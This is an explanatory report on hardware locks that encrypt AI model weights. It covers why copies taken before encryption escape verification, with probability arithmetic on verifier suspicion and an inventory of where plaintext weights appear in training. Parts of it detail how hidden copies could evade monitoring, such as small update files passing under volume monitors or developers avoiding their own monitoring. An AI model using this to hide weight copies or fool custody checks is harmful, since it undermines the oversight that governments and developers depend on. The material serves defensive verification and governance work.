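# Plaintext Model Weights Before Encryption: Copies Made During Training and How to Prevent or Account for Them

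## What a hardware lock on model weights is and when it starts

A hardware lock on an AI model encrypts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, with keys held inside particular chips, so that only those chips can decrypt and run the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists such a lock among the ways governments could keep track of a powerful model. If the model runs only on chips named in advance, anyone who can locate those chips knows where it is running.

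But the lock starts only when the developer encrypts the weights for use. Developers normally train, save and test a model for months before then, and during that time the weights are in plaintext, which means anyone who obtains them can read and use them without a decryption key. Encrypting the weights later does not protect copies made during those months.

### Weights, training steps and checkpoints

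A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program for combining them. The program turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model for a trivial amount compared with the cost of training it. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safety measures or train it further for harmful purposes.

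Training is the search for good values. It starts from random numbers and repeats one operation, the training step, a great many times. In each step the computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the text that really came next, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if w rose slightly (the gradient), and moves w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

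new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The learning rate, η, controls how much each update changes a weight. A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.498. Real training programs refine this rule, usually by keeping running averages of past gradients, but they still read and overwrite the weights at every step. The weights must therefore be available in usable form throughout the run.

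The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for this sort of work, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). An ordinary processor handles varied and unpredictable instructions. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a GPU performs the same few operations very fast on many pieces of data at once. One accelerator cannot hold a large model. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which does not fit on a server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each have only 640. Developers therefore spread large models over many chips, so parts of the weights, or whole copies, are in the memory of many machines.

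Machines break down during training runs that last weeks, so to avoid starting over, the developer regularly saves the state of the run to storage as a checkpoint. The developer can resume training from a checkpoint, or load its weights and use them as a model about as capable as any the run had produced by then.

### Where ordinary encryption stops

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, defines data as at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when a processor is working on it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, explains that data in cloud computing is usually encrypted at rest and in transit, then decrypted for processing.

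Ordinary training follows that pattern and lacks encryption in use. Even if a developer encrypts every checkpoint on disk and every connection between buildings, the machines still have to decrypt the weights into plain numbers in memory before the next training step. The operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all read that memory. As elsiejang1 notes, an administrator or intruder who controls any of these can read it too.

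Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes it as too immature for the scale and speed that even running a model requires. Protecting weights in use therefore means controlling who can read the memory that holds them decrypted. Confidential computing does this by running software inside enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected environments whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a report signed by the chip that identifies the hardware and the software loaded on it.

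### How the lock works

The lock uses public-key cryptography, in which keys come in pairs. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. In a hardware lock, a chip holds the private key. In the scheme Scher and Thiergart list as "Model weights only decryptable by certain chips", the chips have private keys and enclaves, and the developer encrypts the weights with the public keys of the chips that will later run them.

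1. Each approved chip has a private key that never leaves it, and makes the public half available. In existing enclave hardware the chip's identity goes back to a unique secret that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon.
2. The developer encrypts the weights once, with a short ordinary key, and then encrypts that short key separately to each chip's public key. Engineers call this envelope encryption. It spares them from encrypting an enormous file again for every chip.
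3. The encrypted file can now go into ordinary storage, since it is useless without the short key.
4. An approved chip recovers the short key internally, decrypts the weights into its protected memory and runs the model. Answers come out and the weights stay in.

The last step depends on software as well as hardware. An approved chip running the wrong program could write the decrypted weights to a disk, so a sound design releases the key only to a chip that can attest to running the right program. Bartock and colleagues built a small working example using an encrypted model that makes predictions from sample health data. The program meant to run the model creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. One service checks the attestation, and a second, the key broker, compares the attestation's contents with expected values. If everything matches, the broker sends the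 decryption key, encrypted so that only that program can open it.

Scher and Thiergart warn that, without substantial hardening, the scheme is unlikely to survive physical attacks that extract the private key from a chip. This is a serious limitation because every approved chip can open the same file, so an attacker who extracts the key from just one can decrypt the weights on any computer. Existing products offer limited protection against physical attacks. *Confidential computing*, a briefing by Attoresi from the European Union's data protection supervisor, finds that the technology stops some basic physical attacks but generally not sophisticated ones, nor attacks through the supply chain. The think tank RAND made physical protection a requirement for its higher security levels in 2024 and, according to elsiejang1, observed that the GPUs of the time did not have it.

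Hardening is possible in principle. Scher and Thiergart mention one design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which puts a secure processor next to the AI chip and encloses both to make it hard to get at keys or weights. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues sketch an enclosure whose physical structure serves as the private key, so cutting into it destroys the key. They call the idea speculative and do not know whether normal wear would deform the material and disable the device.

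### The thief and the developer

How much the caveat matters depends on whom the lock is meant to stop, and there are two candidates.

The first is a thief, who might be a hacker, a foreign intelligence officer or a dishonest employee of a cloud company. Thieves start without the weights. If the weights are locked, thieves can copy the file but not read it, and they may never get physical access to the chip. Most of the engineering work is meant to stop thieves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, for instance, take their targets from RAND's five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for systems that can withstand attempted theft by groups ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states.

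The second is the developer, the organisation that trained the model and has promised to keep no copy outside the lock. The developer starts with the weights in plaintext, encrypts them itself, and often controls the keys too. In a typical cloud arrangement, the model's owner decides which machines may receive the decryption key. This is sensible for an owner who distrusts the cloud company, but it does not restrain the owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can decrypt the weights after a simple edit to the key service's policy. The developer can do the same with its own account. Generating the key inside the enclave and never letting it out prevents this, and by their reading SL4 and SL5 effectively require it. It does not affect a copy that the developer set aside before the key existed.

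Between states, the main worry is the developer. Suppose two governments agree to run their most capable models only on chips that both can monitor. Each has to fear that the other's laboratory will lock one copy for the inspectors and keep a second on a drive, to run on undeclared chips. Each may trust the other to prevent theft by outsiders, since neither wants its own model stolen. Scher and Thiergart assume that the violators are well-resourced states. When they discuss a related measure, confining weights to the data centre that trained them, they add that the security has to hold against insiders from the host country. The caveat about physical tampering is also most serious here, because a state that houses the chips has time to take one apart unless somebody is watching.

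An agreement of this kind needs a verifier, the outside party that has to be convinced, such as an inspectorate or the other state. Harack and colleagues argue that verification may be a precondition for any deal where a hidden violation would be an unacceptable danger. Their example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states accepted only after solving the verification problem, which took decades. They contrast it with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Which precedent fits a hidden copy of an AI model depends on how much power the model confers, which they consider uncertain. If both sides believe a model is militarily decisive, the chemical precedent looks like the better guide.

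The claim "we kept no other copy" is hard to verify because a state may need a great deal of evidence to prove that it has nothing hidden. Harack and colleagues consider it "extremely difficult" to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied a given set of data. Inspectors can count chips, which are finite physical objects, but copying a file uses up nothing and leaves the original unchanged.

### The plaintext window

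The plaintext window opens when a model's weights first become worth copying and closes when no plaintext copy remains outside the hardware lock. It normally opens well before anyone considers a lock. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a developer prepares a model for use in enclaves after training and fine-tuning are complete. If training and fine-tuning took place outside an enclave, the finished weights already exist unencrypted somewhere, such as in the developer's own storage.

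In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 1,024 accelerators for 90 days, tests it for 30 days, and applies the lock on day 121. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights occupy 2 terabytes (TB).

| Day | What happens | Where plaintext weights exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training starts from random numbers | Accelerator memory, with nothing yet worth copying |
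| 1 to 90 | Training steps, with checkpoints at intervals | Accelerator memory and checkpoint storage |
| End of 90 | Training finishes | The same places, now including the finished 2 TB model |
| 91 to 120 | Staff test the model | Storage, and every machine that loads the model for a test |
| 121 | The developer encrypts the weights to the approved chips | Nowhere outside the lock, if the developer has destroyed every other copy |

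The model's size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. The cluster is smaller than those used for the largest runs, which, according to Harack and colleagues, typically keep tens of thousands of chips working in tight synchrony for months. Using fewer chips simplifies the arithmetic and, if anything, understates the developer's problem, because fewer machines handle the weights.

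Producing those 2 TB takes 1,024 accelerators running for 90 days, or about 2.2 million accelerator-hours. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link takes about 27 minutes, and the copy fits on a single drive. Anyone who wants to use the copy needs 25 H100s to hold the weights in memory. Even if answering questions doubled that number, it would be about a twentieth of the training cluster.

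The window opens when the weights become worth taking, which is a matter of judgement. If only the finished model is worth taking, the window opens at the end of day 90 and lasts at least the 30 days of testing. If the half-trained model of day 45 is already worth taking, the window lasts at least 75 days. The closing date is less debatable, but day 121 is only the earliest it can be. If a forgotten test copy stays on a disk until someone wipes it on day 200, the window stays open until then, and if nobody ever wipes the copy, the window never closes.

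## What encrypting a finished model can and cannot show

Suppose inspectors watch the developer encrypt the weights on day 121 of the example run so that only chips on an approved list can decrypt them. The inspectors examine the chips and the program that will run on them, and find nothing wrong. They now have good reason to think nobody will get the model out of those chips, but they still do not know whether somebody copied the unencrypted weights on day 100.

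The reasoning behind that last sentence has four premises:

1. Before the lock, somebody could read the weights.
2. Reading a file leaves no lasting mark in its contents.
3. A copy will run on hardware outside the lock.
4. The copy stays useful.

If all four premises are true, a copy made before encryption works as well as ever, and examining the encrypted model cannot reveal it. Encryption therefore limits only later attempts to copy the model. Anyone who claims that encryption has dealt with earlier copies is denying at least one of the premises, so it matters how each could be false.

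### Testing the premises

Whoever encrypts a finished model must first have it in readable form. *Tessera* (2026), a design for running encrypted models on small devices outside data centres, is typical. It uses envelope encryption, with the short key tied to one device and one approved application. The device's operating system handles only encrypted data, but the developer generates the key, starts with the unencrypted weights, and could keep both. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that have a model's weights permanently built into the silicon. The manufacturer also needs a readable file of the weights to lay out such a chip.

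A developer can encrypt the weights before the model is finished, which is the best reply to the first premise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. A secure processor controls what goes in and out of each GPU and encrypts any piece of the weights that leaves it, while a national or multilateral body controls the decryption keys. Researchers can train and evaluate the model but need that body's approval to deploy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights inaccessible even to itself, starting with initial pretraining. If this works, the first premise is false and the argument fails. But the protection has to be in place before the weights become worth copying, and a developer cannot add it later to a model that it trained with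 unencrypted weights.

The second premise is true of the file itself, but copying the file may leave traces in the systems around it. A storage server may log the read, or a network monitor may record 2 TB of outbound traffic. These records are evidence of copying, but encryption does not produce them, and their value depends on who kept them and whether the developer could edit them.

An owner can also mark the weights. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, discusses watermarks that prove ownership and fingerprints that differ from device to device, so the owner can trace a leak. These help once a copy is found, but they do not stop an adversary from using a stolen model in private. A copy made before the developer added the fingerprint does not carry it.

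Governments would also have to control the hardware outside the lock to make the third premise false. Scher and Thiergart consider a world in which nearly all AI chips come under a governance authority, which could restrict them to approved models. That restriction alone would not stop a hidden copy of an approved model, so the authority would also need to know where each chip was running the model, or to license each period of use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that could be licensed this way, which slow down or stop working without ongoing approval. A developer with a hidden copy would then have trouble finding anywhere to run it.

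This objection is strong in principle, but its force depends on how many chips the model needs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such restrictions would take two to six years to put in place. They think the restrictions may be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than about 64 leading chips. For a model that runs on consumer hardware, the restrictions are probably infeasible, although they might still help if that hardware runs the model very slowly. The example model fits in the memory of 25 H100s, well under 64. Chips that customers bought before the new features existed are also a problem. And if a government did control nearly every chip, that control would stop the hidden copy whether or not the official one was locked.

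One objection to the fourth premise is that models go out of date, so a copy from day 90 may be of little interest once better models are widely available. That takes time, and the owner cannot speed it up by revoking access. Oesch and colleagues point out that revocation can cut a device off from future keys and updates but cannot recall weights that somebody has already extracted. How quickly the copy loses value depends on what its holder wants it for. A company selling access to the model loses its advantage when a competitor releases a better one, whereas a military that wants it for one planned operation may need it for only a month.

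### The lock as evidence

The same point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose that before the lock the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody took a copy. Write C for "somebody took a copy" and E for whatever the verifier then observes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

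P(E | C) is the chance of observing E if somebody took a copy, and P(E | not C) is the chance of observing it if nobody did. Observing E changes the estimated chance that somebody took a copy only if these two differ.

A working lock looks the same in both cases. The verifier is certain to see it if there is a hidden copy and certain to see it if there is none, so the calculation is:

(1 × 0.10) / (1 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.10

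A 10% suspicion that someone copied the weights before encryption stays at 10%. Stronger encryption and more careful chip inspection do not change it, because the result would be the same whether or not such a copy exists.

Compare a monitoring record that covers the whole plaintext window, would reveal 80% of copying, and shows nothing. If somebody took a copy, there was only a 20% chance of a clean record. If nobody did, a clean record was certain, assuming that the monitoring raises no false alarms. Then:

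(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.022

A clean record lowers the suspicion to about 2.2%. False alarms have little effect on this estimate, which would be 2.3% if the monitoring wrongly flagged 5% of honest developers.

The 80% matters much more, and a verifier should ask where it comes from. If the monitoring covers only half of the opportunities for copying and detects 80% of attempts in that half, it detects 40% overall, and a clean record lowers the suspicion only to 6.3%. Worse, a developer that runs its own monitoring may know which 20% of attempts the monitoring misses, and if it copies the file only in those ways, the record will still be clean. The verifier therefore needs the detection rate against a developer that is trying to avoid detection, which may be far below the average.

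| What the verifier observes | Chance of this if somebody took a copy | Chance of this if nobody did | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working lock | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A clean record that would reveal 80% of copying | 20% | 100% | 2.2% |
| A clean record covering half of the opportunities | 60% | 100% | 6.3% |
| A clean record, when the developer knows how to avoid it | 100% | 100% | 10% |

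Without evidence about how dishonest developers behave, a developer's agreement to the lock gives the verifier little reason to become more or less suspicious. A developer with something to hide might be more likely to refuse. If 90% of honest developers and 80% of dishonest ones would agree, agreement lowers the estimated probability that the developer is dishonest from 10% to 9%. But dishonest developers could easily have more incentive to agree. An honest developer that locks its only copy could lose the model if the approved chips failed or the key holder withdrew access, while a developer with a spare copy has less to lose. If the two percentages were reversed, agreement would raise the probability from 10% to about 11%.

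### Changing the key, matching a hash and other hard cases

Developers can offer several further assurances along with a lock. Most of them are worth having, but for other reasons.

Changing the key periodically protects against a thief who has stolen an old one, because the old key will not open files encrypted under the new one. It has no effect on a plaintext copy, which needs no key.

Matching a hash is more useful because it can show that the model on the approved chips is the one inspectors tested. A hash is a short code computed from a file by a known procedure. In practice, only the same file produces the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Inspectors can record the hash of the model they tested and compare it with the hash of the model on the chips. If the two match, the developer has not substituted a weaker model. But an exact hidden copy would have the same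 hash, so a match does not show how many other copies exist. The hash would also be little use in searching for hidden copies, because changing a single weight slightly produces a completely different hash and a model that behaves almost identically.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners who trained outside an enclave to destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready, because a leftover file gives thieves an easier target. Deleting the original in front of inspectors shows at most that one file is gone, since a developer with a second copy would be just as willing to delete it.

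A signed declaration has a similar weakness. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that a model's producer publish tamper-proof claims about it as "signed attestations". Unlike a chip's attestation, these are the producer's own statements. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but a developer who kept a copy can sign a declaration that it kept none. The declaration may still do some good if lying carries a penalty, and it gives an employee who knows better a specific claim to contradict, though the useful evidence then comes from the employee. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, and note their strong precedent.

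Training the model further after the lock is the hardest case, because it reduces the value of a hidden copy. Suppose the developer moves the model into protected hardware on day 121 and trains it there for ten more days on all 1,024 accelerators. A copy from day 90 lacks the improvement from those 10,240 accelerator-days. But the copy works as well as it did before, and its holder can train it too. With 256 comparable accelerators, the same amount of training would take 40 days. A developer who kept a copy has the data and methods to do this, though a thief might not. Further training therefore makes a hidden copy less attractive but no less likely to exist. A verifier could reasonably stop worrying about the copy once the locked model was far enough ahead, but ten days of training would rarely be enough for that.

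### What published designs cover

Engineers who design encrypted-weight systems tend to be fairly clear about these limits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to the confidentiality of a model during inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. They exclude training and fine-tuning, and they warn that insecure backups of the weights may defeat the protection.

They briefly offer two remedies for the plaintext that exists before encryption. The developer can harden the training machines as well as it can and destroy the plaintext as soon as it has encrypted the weights, which they call a "best-effort" approach. Or it can train the model and encrypt the weights inside an enclave, so the plaintext never leaves. Either might be acceptable to a developer worried about theft. The first gives much less assurance to a verifier who suspects the developer, because the developer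 controls the training machines and destroys the plaintext itself.

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a more recent design, is an open specification from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company that Anthropic has since acquired, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (2026). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, described it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026). The model's builder and a custodian both sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware evidence they will accept. The custodian's key service releases the key only to a program whose attestation matches the manifest, as the key broker does in Bartock and colleagues' example. The service issues a fresh challenge each time so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The program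 must renew its permission on a schedule, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

WCM is meant for weights that leave the builder's own servers, such as when a customer insists on running a model on its own infrastructure. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Siddique's summary that "WCM protects the model from the customer." The builder helps write the policy, but in an arms-control setting the builder would be the party under suspicion. An inspectorate could perhaps act as the custodian, which would give it a say over every later release of the key, but it would still know nothing about copies the builder made before signing.

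The evidence so far also does not show that WCM provides a working guarantee. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public demonstration, however, uses synthetic attestations and a placeholder key in an ordinary program, and the 91 published tests check the protocol's logic but do not verify a GPU's cryptography. A valid signature also does not show whether the key is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker. Siddique cautions in the Agentic AI Foundation article that checking that a machine runs the approved program does not establish that the program is safe. If the approved program can export weights, the attested copy can too.

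*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) criticises enclaves for protecting the place where a model runs but not the model file itself. Once an owner distributes a model, a fully working copy can end up outside the enclave. The paper proposes locking the model itself by removing selected weights and storing their positions and values as a secret key. Without the key, a copy of the locked file does not work properly. This would help against customers and thieves, but the procedure starts with a trained, fully working network, and the developer who has that network does not need the locked version.

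*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a stronger claim for enclaves. It cites Keyfort, which extends an existing enclave system to preserve an enclave's state across software updates and moves between machines. It argues that guarantees of this kind against cloning matter for governance because they "prevent covert model replication". That claim can hold only for a model that has never existed outside an enclave. If the developer loaded the weights into the enclave from a file on its own storage, it can replicate the model from that file without using the enclave.

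### What the lock does achieve

Encrypting the finished model is still worthwhile. The model may be in use for years after its release, on machines that belong to cloud companies and customers, and each of those machines would be another place to steal unencrypted weights from. If the weights are encrypted, a thief has to defeat the key service, the approved program or the chip itself.

A lock can substantially reduce the verifier's overall estimate of the chance that somebody has copied the weights. Suppose, as before, that there is a 10% chance that somebody copied them before the lock, and that without a lock there would be a separate 10% chance of somebody copying them during the following year. The chance of at least one copy is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%. If the lock prevents nine out of ten of the later copies, the second risk drops to 1% and the total to 10.9%. A perfect lock would reduce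 the total to 10%, the risk from before day 121.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each time the key service is used to decrypt the weights, so that the owner can trace illicit uses. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when an approved machine needs to load the model, which gives an intruder fewer chances to request a key. If a verifier received the same log from a service that the developer could not alter, the verifier could count how often each approved chip had loaded the model and investigate any key release it could not explain.

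## Finding every plaintext copy and judging what it is worth

By day 121 of the example run, the training machines have overwritten the weights in memory many thousands of times, saved them to disk thousands of times, and sent them to other machines that generate text or run tests. Researchers have also copied them for experiments. A developer who wants to close the plaintext window has to find every copy that remains, and a verifier has to judge which of them would matter if somebody kept one.

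### Memory in the training machines

Training needs more numbers than the weights themselves. The optimiser, which applies the updates, is usually a version of Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next update. Training programs also tend to keep a second copy of the weights at higher precision, because 2-byte numbers are too coarse to record small updates. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, the next value above 0.5 is about 0.504, so a weight that should rise from 0.5 to 0.5001 would be rounded back to 0.5. A 4-byte copy keeps the small change, and the program rounds that copy to 2 bytes for most of the arithmetic.

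For one trillion parameters, the sizes are:

- working weights, at 2 bytes each: 2 TB
- full-precision copy, at 4 bytes each: 4 TB
- two optimiser averages, at 4 bytes each: 8 TB

The total is 14 TB, including 12 TB for the optimiser, which is six times the size of the working weights. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same ratio for the Adam optimiser.

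Someone who wants to run the model needs only the 2 TB version. The 4 TB version is also a complete copy, since anyone can round its weights to the lower precision. The two averages describe how the weights were changing and can't be run as a model, but they help someone who wants to continue the training.

The cluster could hold each of these numbers once, at about 14 GB per accelerator. Often it holds several copies of the working weights so that different groups of accelerators can process different text in parallel. If each group of 128 accelerators holds a complete set, at about 16 GB per accelerator, the example cluster has eight copies of the weights in memory. Each training step overwrites them, but the last values may remain after the job ends. RAND (2024) cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read what another had left in a GPU's memory. *AI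 Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, gives the same warning about accelerators that several customers share.

### Checkpoints, backups and broken machines

How often a developer saves a checkpoint depends mainly on how often something breaks. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and, according to *Checkmate* (2025), had 419 failures, or about one every three hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a similar figure for any cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs, counting only GPU faults. The example cluster is a sixteenth the size of Meta's, so it would have a failure about every two days if failures rise in proportion to the number of chips.

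Engineers also stop runs on purpose, to fix code or change the training method. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 GPUs, almost exactly the size of the example run, that started 28 times in ten days. At that rate, the example run would start about 250 times in 90 days, each time from saved state.

Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes or 100 training steps as typical intervals for saving checkpoints to remote storage. At 30-minute intervals, the example run writes 4,320 checkpoints. Keeping them all would take 60,000 TB, so the developer will delete most, but keeping even one full checkpoint a day takes 1,260 TB by day 90. The developer has good reasons to keep some, because engineers go back to an earlier state if training goes wrong, and later experiments may need a model from the middle of the run.

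Checkpoint traffic makes theft harder to notice. It totals 672 TB a day, so copying the 2 TB of weights once adds only 0.3%. A monitor that only measures volume on the storage network has little chance of detecting that copy.

Recent engineering work aims to save checkpoints even more often. *Checkmate* estimates that the best interval for Llama 3 405B with ordinary methods was every 32 training steps, and that failures and saving would still have wasted over 300,000 GPU-hours. It proposes saving at every step by copying gradients as they cross the network. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) also treats a checkpoint at every step as a realistic requirement. ByteDance's system already does this, slowing training by less than 0.9%. Each machine saves its piece of the training state in its own main memory and solid-state drive, and sends a second copy to a machine in a different group. *TierCheck* (Han,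 Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps small records of recent changes in the memory of the same machine and its neighbours, and moves full checkpoints to remote storage in the background.

These designs put pieces of the model on the local drives or in the memory of every machine in the cluster, including machines that later leave it. When ByteDance's system detects a possible fault, it removes a whole group of machines at once, because finding the faulty one first would keep the others idle. In one case it removed six, and engineers tested them for several days before finding that two were defective. In the example cluster, with eight accelerators per machine, each machine would hold its own 1/128 of the training state and another machine's 1/128. A single drive doesn't hold enough to run the model, but it still has to be wiped before it goes for repair or disposal.

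Complete backups are a bigger concern. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports that its small team lost the final checkpoint of an earlier model when the rented machine shut itself down. For the next run, a separate computer copied the newest checkpoint off the rented machine about every two hours, and the rented machine could shut down only after the other computer confirmed that the final copy was safe. These backups were sensible, but they kept a complete plaintext model on a second machine in another location throughout the run.

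### Reinforcement learning sends weights to other machines

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers now usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training step makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose that in the example run, pretraining takes the first 70 days and reinforcement learning takes the last 20.

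Most systems divide this work between two sets of machines. The trainers update the weights, while the rollout machines run the model to produce attempts. After every update, the trainers send the new weights to the rollout machines. *WeightBridge* (2026), a software library for these transfers, lets the rollout machines either wait for the new weights, which leaves them idle, or keep using the old ones during the transfer, so some attempts come from a slightly outdated model.

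The rollout machines take up a large part of the hardware. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model, training for 43.5% and grading for the rest. If half of the example cluster produced rollouts and each copy of the model used 32 accelerators, 16 complete copies would exist outside the trainers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the trainers send updated weights to every GPU in a separate pool and each group of GPUs there holds the full model. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, describes a transfer system that can deliver new weights in under a second. The same amount of data would take 27 minutes over the 10-gigabit link considered earlier.

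The machines can be far apart and belong to different companies. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained a model of 1.04 trillion parameters, about the size of the example. An outside firm, Fireworks AI, ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor's trainers uploaded the changes in the weights to a shared folder in Amazon's cloud storage. Each cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the current model, without needing a direct connection to the trainers.

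Cursor's uploads were only a few gigabytes each. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so little at each step that most of the 2-byte values stay the same after rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) uses this to shrink the transfers by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 with further compression, and the receiving machine still reconstructs the weights exactly. An update for the example model would be about 20 GB and take 16 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit link.

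Small updates save money but make verification harder, because anyone with one complete copy and every update since then can rebuild the latest version. A developer that hid a copy on day 70 could keep it current until day 90 by saving the update files. If each step took 30 minutes, there would be 960 files of 20 GB, or 19 TB in total. Each file would be far smaller than the 2 TB model, so a monitor that watches for very large transfers would miss all of them. Although each update file is useless on its own, the inventory therefore has to include them.

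### Tests, experiments and smaller versions

Developers test throughout training, although testing in the example run's timetable begins on day 91. To evaluate a training step, Cursor's system moved GPUs to a separate deployment and copied that step's checkpoint to them, sometimes from another region. Whether the copy remains afterwards depends on how the test servers store files and who deletes them.

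Experiments produce further copies. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the team training this Japanese model took one checkpoint from the middle of the first phase and trained it in eight different ways, for 100,000 steps each, to decide which new data to add. This produced eight more models, all at least roughly as capable as that checkpoint. Cursor also took a checkpoint from the middle of a run and used it to train extra layers that make the finished model faster.

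Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by reading and changing its internal values while it runs. They generally need the weights in a program they can modify, which is about the hardest kind of access to restrict. Debugging can also leave unintended copies. When a training program crashes, the system may write its memory to disk as a crash dump for engineers to inspect, and the dump can contain pieces of the weights.

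Developers also make smaller versions of a model that are cheaper to run. At 1 byte per parameter, the example model takes 1 TB. For part of its model, Cursor used a 4-bit format in which each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scaling factor, for an average of 4.5 bits per value. If that format worked for every weight in the example model, the model would take about 0.56 TB and fit on one server with eight H100s, while the 2-byte version needs 25 H100s. Such compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The compressed file may still be the best copy for someone with few hidden chips, and an inventory that lists only files of 2 TB or more would omit it.

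A distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, is harder to classify. It has different weights, so it is not a copy in the ordinary sense, but it may reproduce much of what the larger model can do. An agreement would have to state whether it counts as a copy.

Outside evaluators receive the weights if they run the model on their own machines, as Fireworks AI did for Cursor's rollouts. The developer then depends on another organisation to delete the files. Evaluators who use the model through a web interface receive no weights.

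### The inventory for the example run

| Where weights appear | Who can read them | How long they last | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Whoever controls the training program or the operating system | Until the next step, or until someone clears the memory after the job | 2 TB per complete set |
| Optimiser's full-precision copy | The same people | The same | 4 TB, plus 8 TB of averages |
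| Main memory and local drives | Machine administrators and repair staff | A few steps, but longer on machines that leave the cluster | 14 TB across the cluster, or 28 TB with a second copy |
| Periodic checkpoints | Training staff and storage administrators | Hours to years, depending on the retention policy | 14 TB each |
| Backups | Backup administrators and any storage company | Often longer than the original | 2 or 14 TB each |
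| Rollout machines | Their operators, who may work for another company | Until the next update, or until someone clears them after the run | 2 TB per copy |
| Update files | Anyone with access to the shared storage | Until someone deletes them | A few GB to about 20 GB per step |
| Test servers | Testing staff | The length of the test, or longer if files stay in a cache | 2 TB |
| Interpretability and other experiments | Individual researchers | Until the researcher deletes them | 2 TB, or 14 TB to continue training |
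| Crash dumps | Engineers with access to the logs | Until someone deletes them | Fragments |
| Compressed versions | Staff who prepare the model for use | Often as long as the model is in use | 0.5 to 1 TB |
| Transfers between sites | Network and storage operators at both ends | Seconds on the cable, longer in temporary storage | 2 or 14 TB |
| Outside evaluators and partners | Their staff | Beyond the developer's direct control | Nothing through an interface, otherwise up to 2 TB |

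The short-lived copies matter only if somebody saves them using a program with access to that memory, but the long-lived ones matter if people simply neglect them.

### Copies that nobody is tracking

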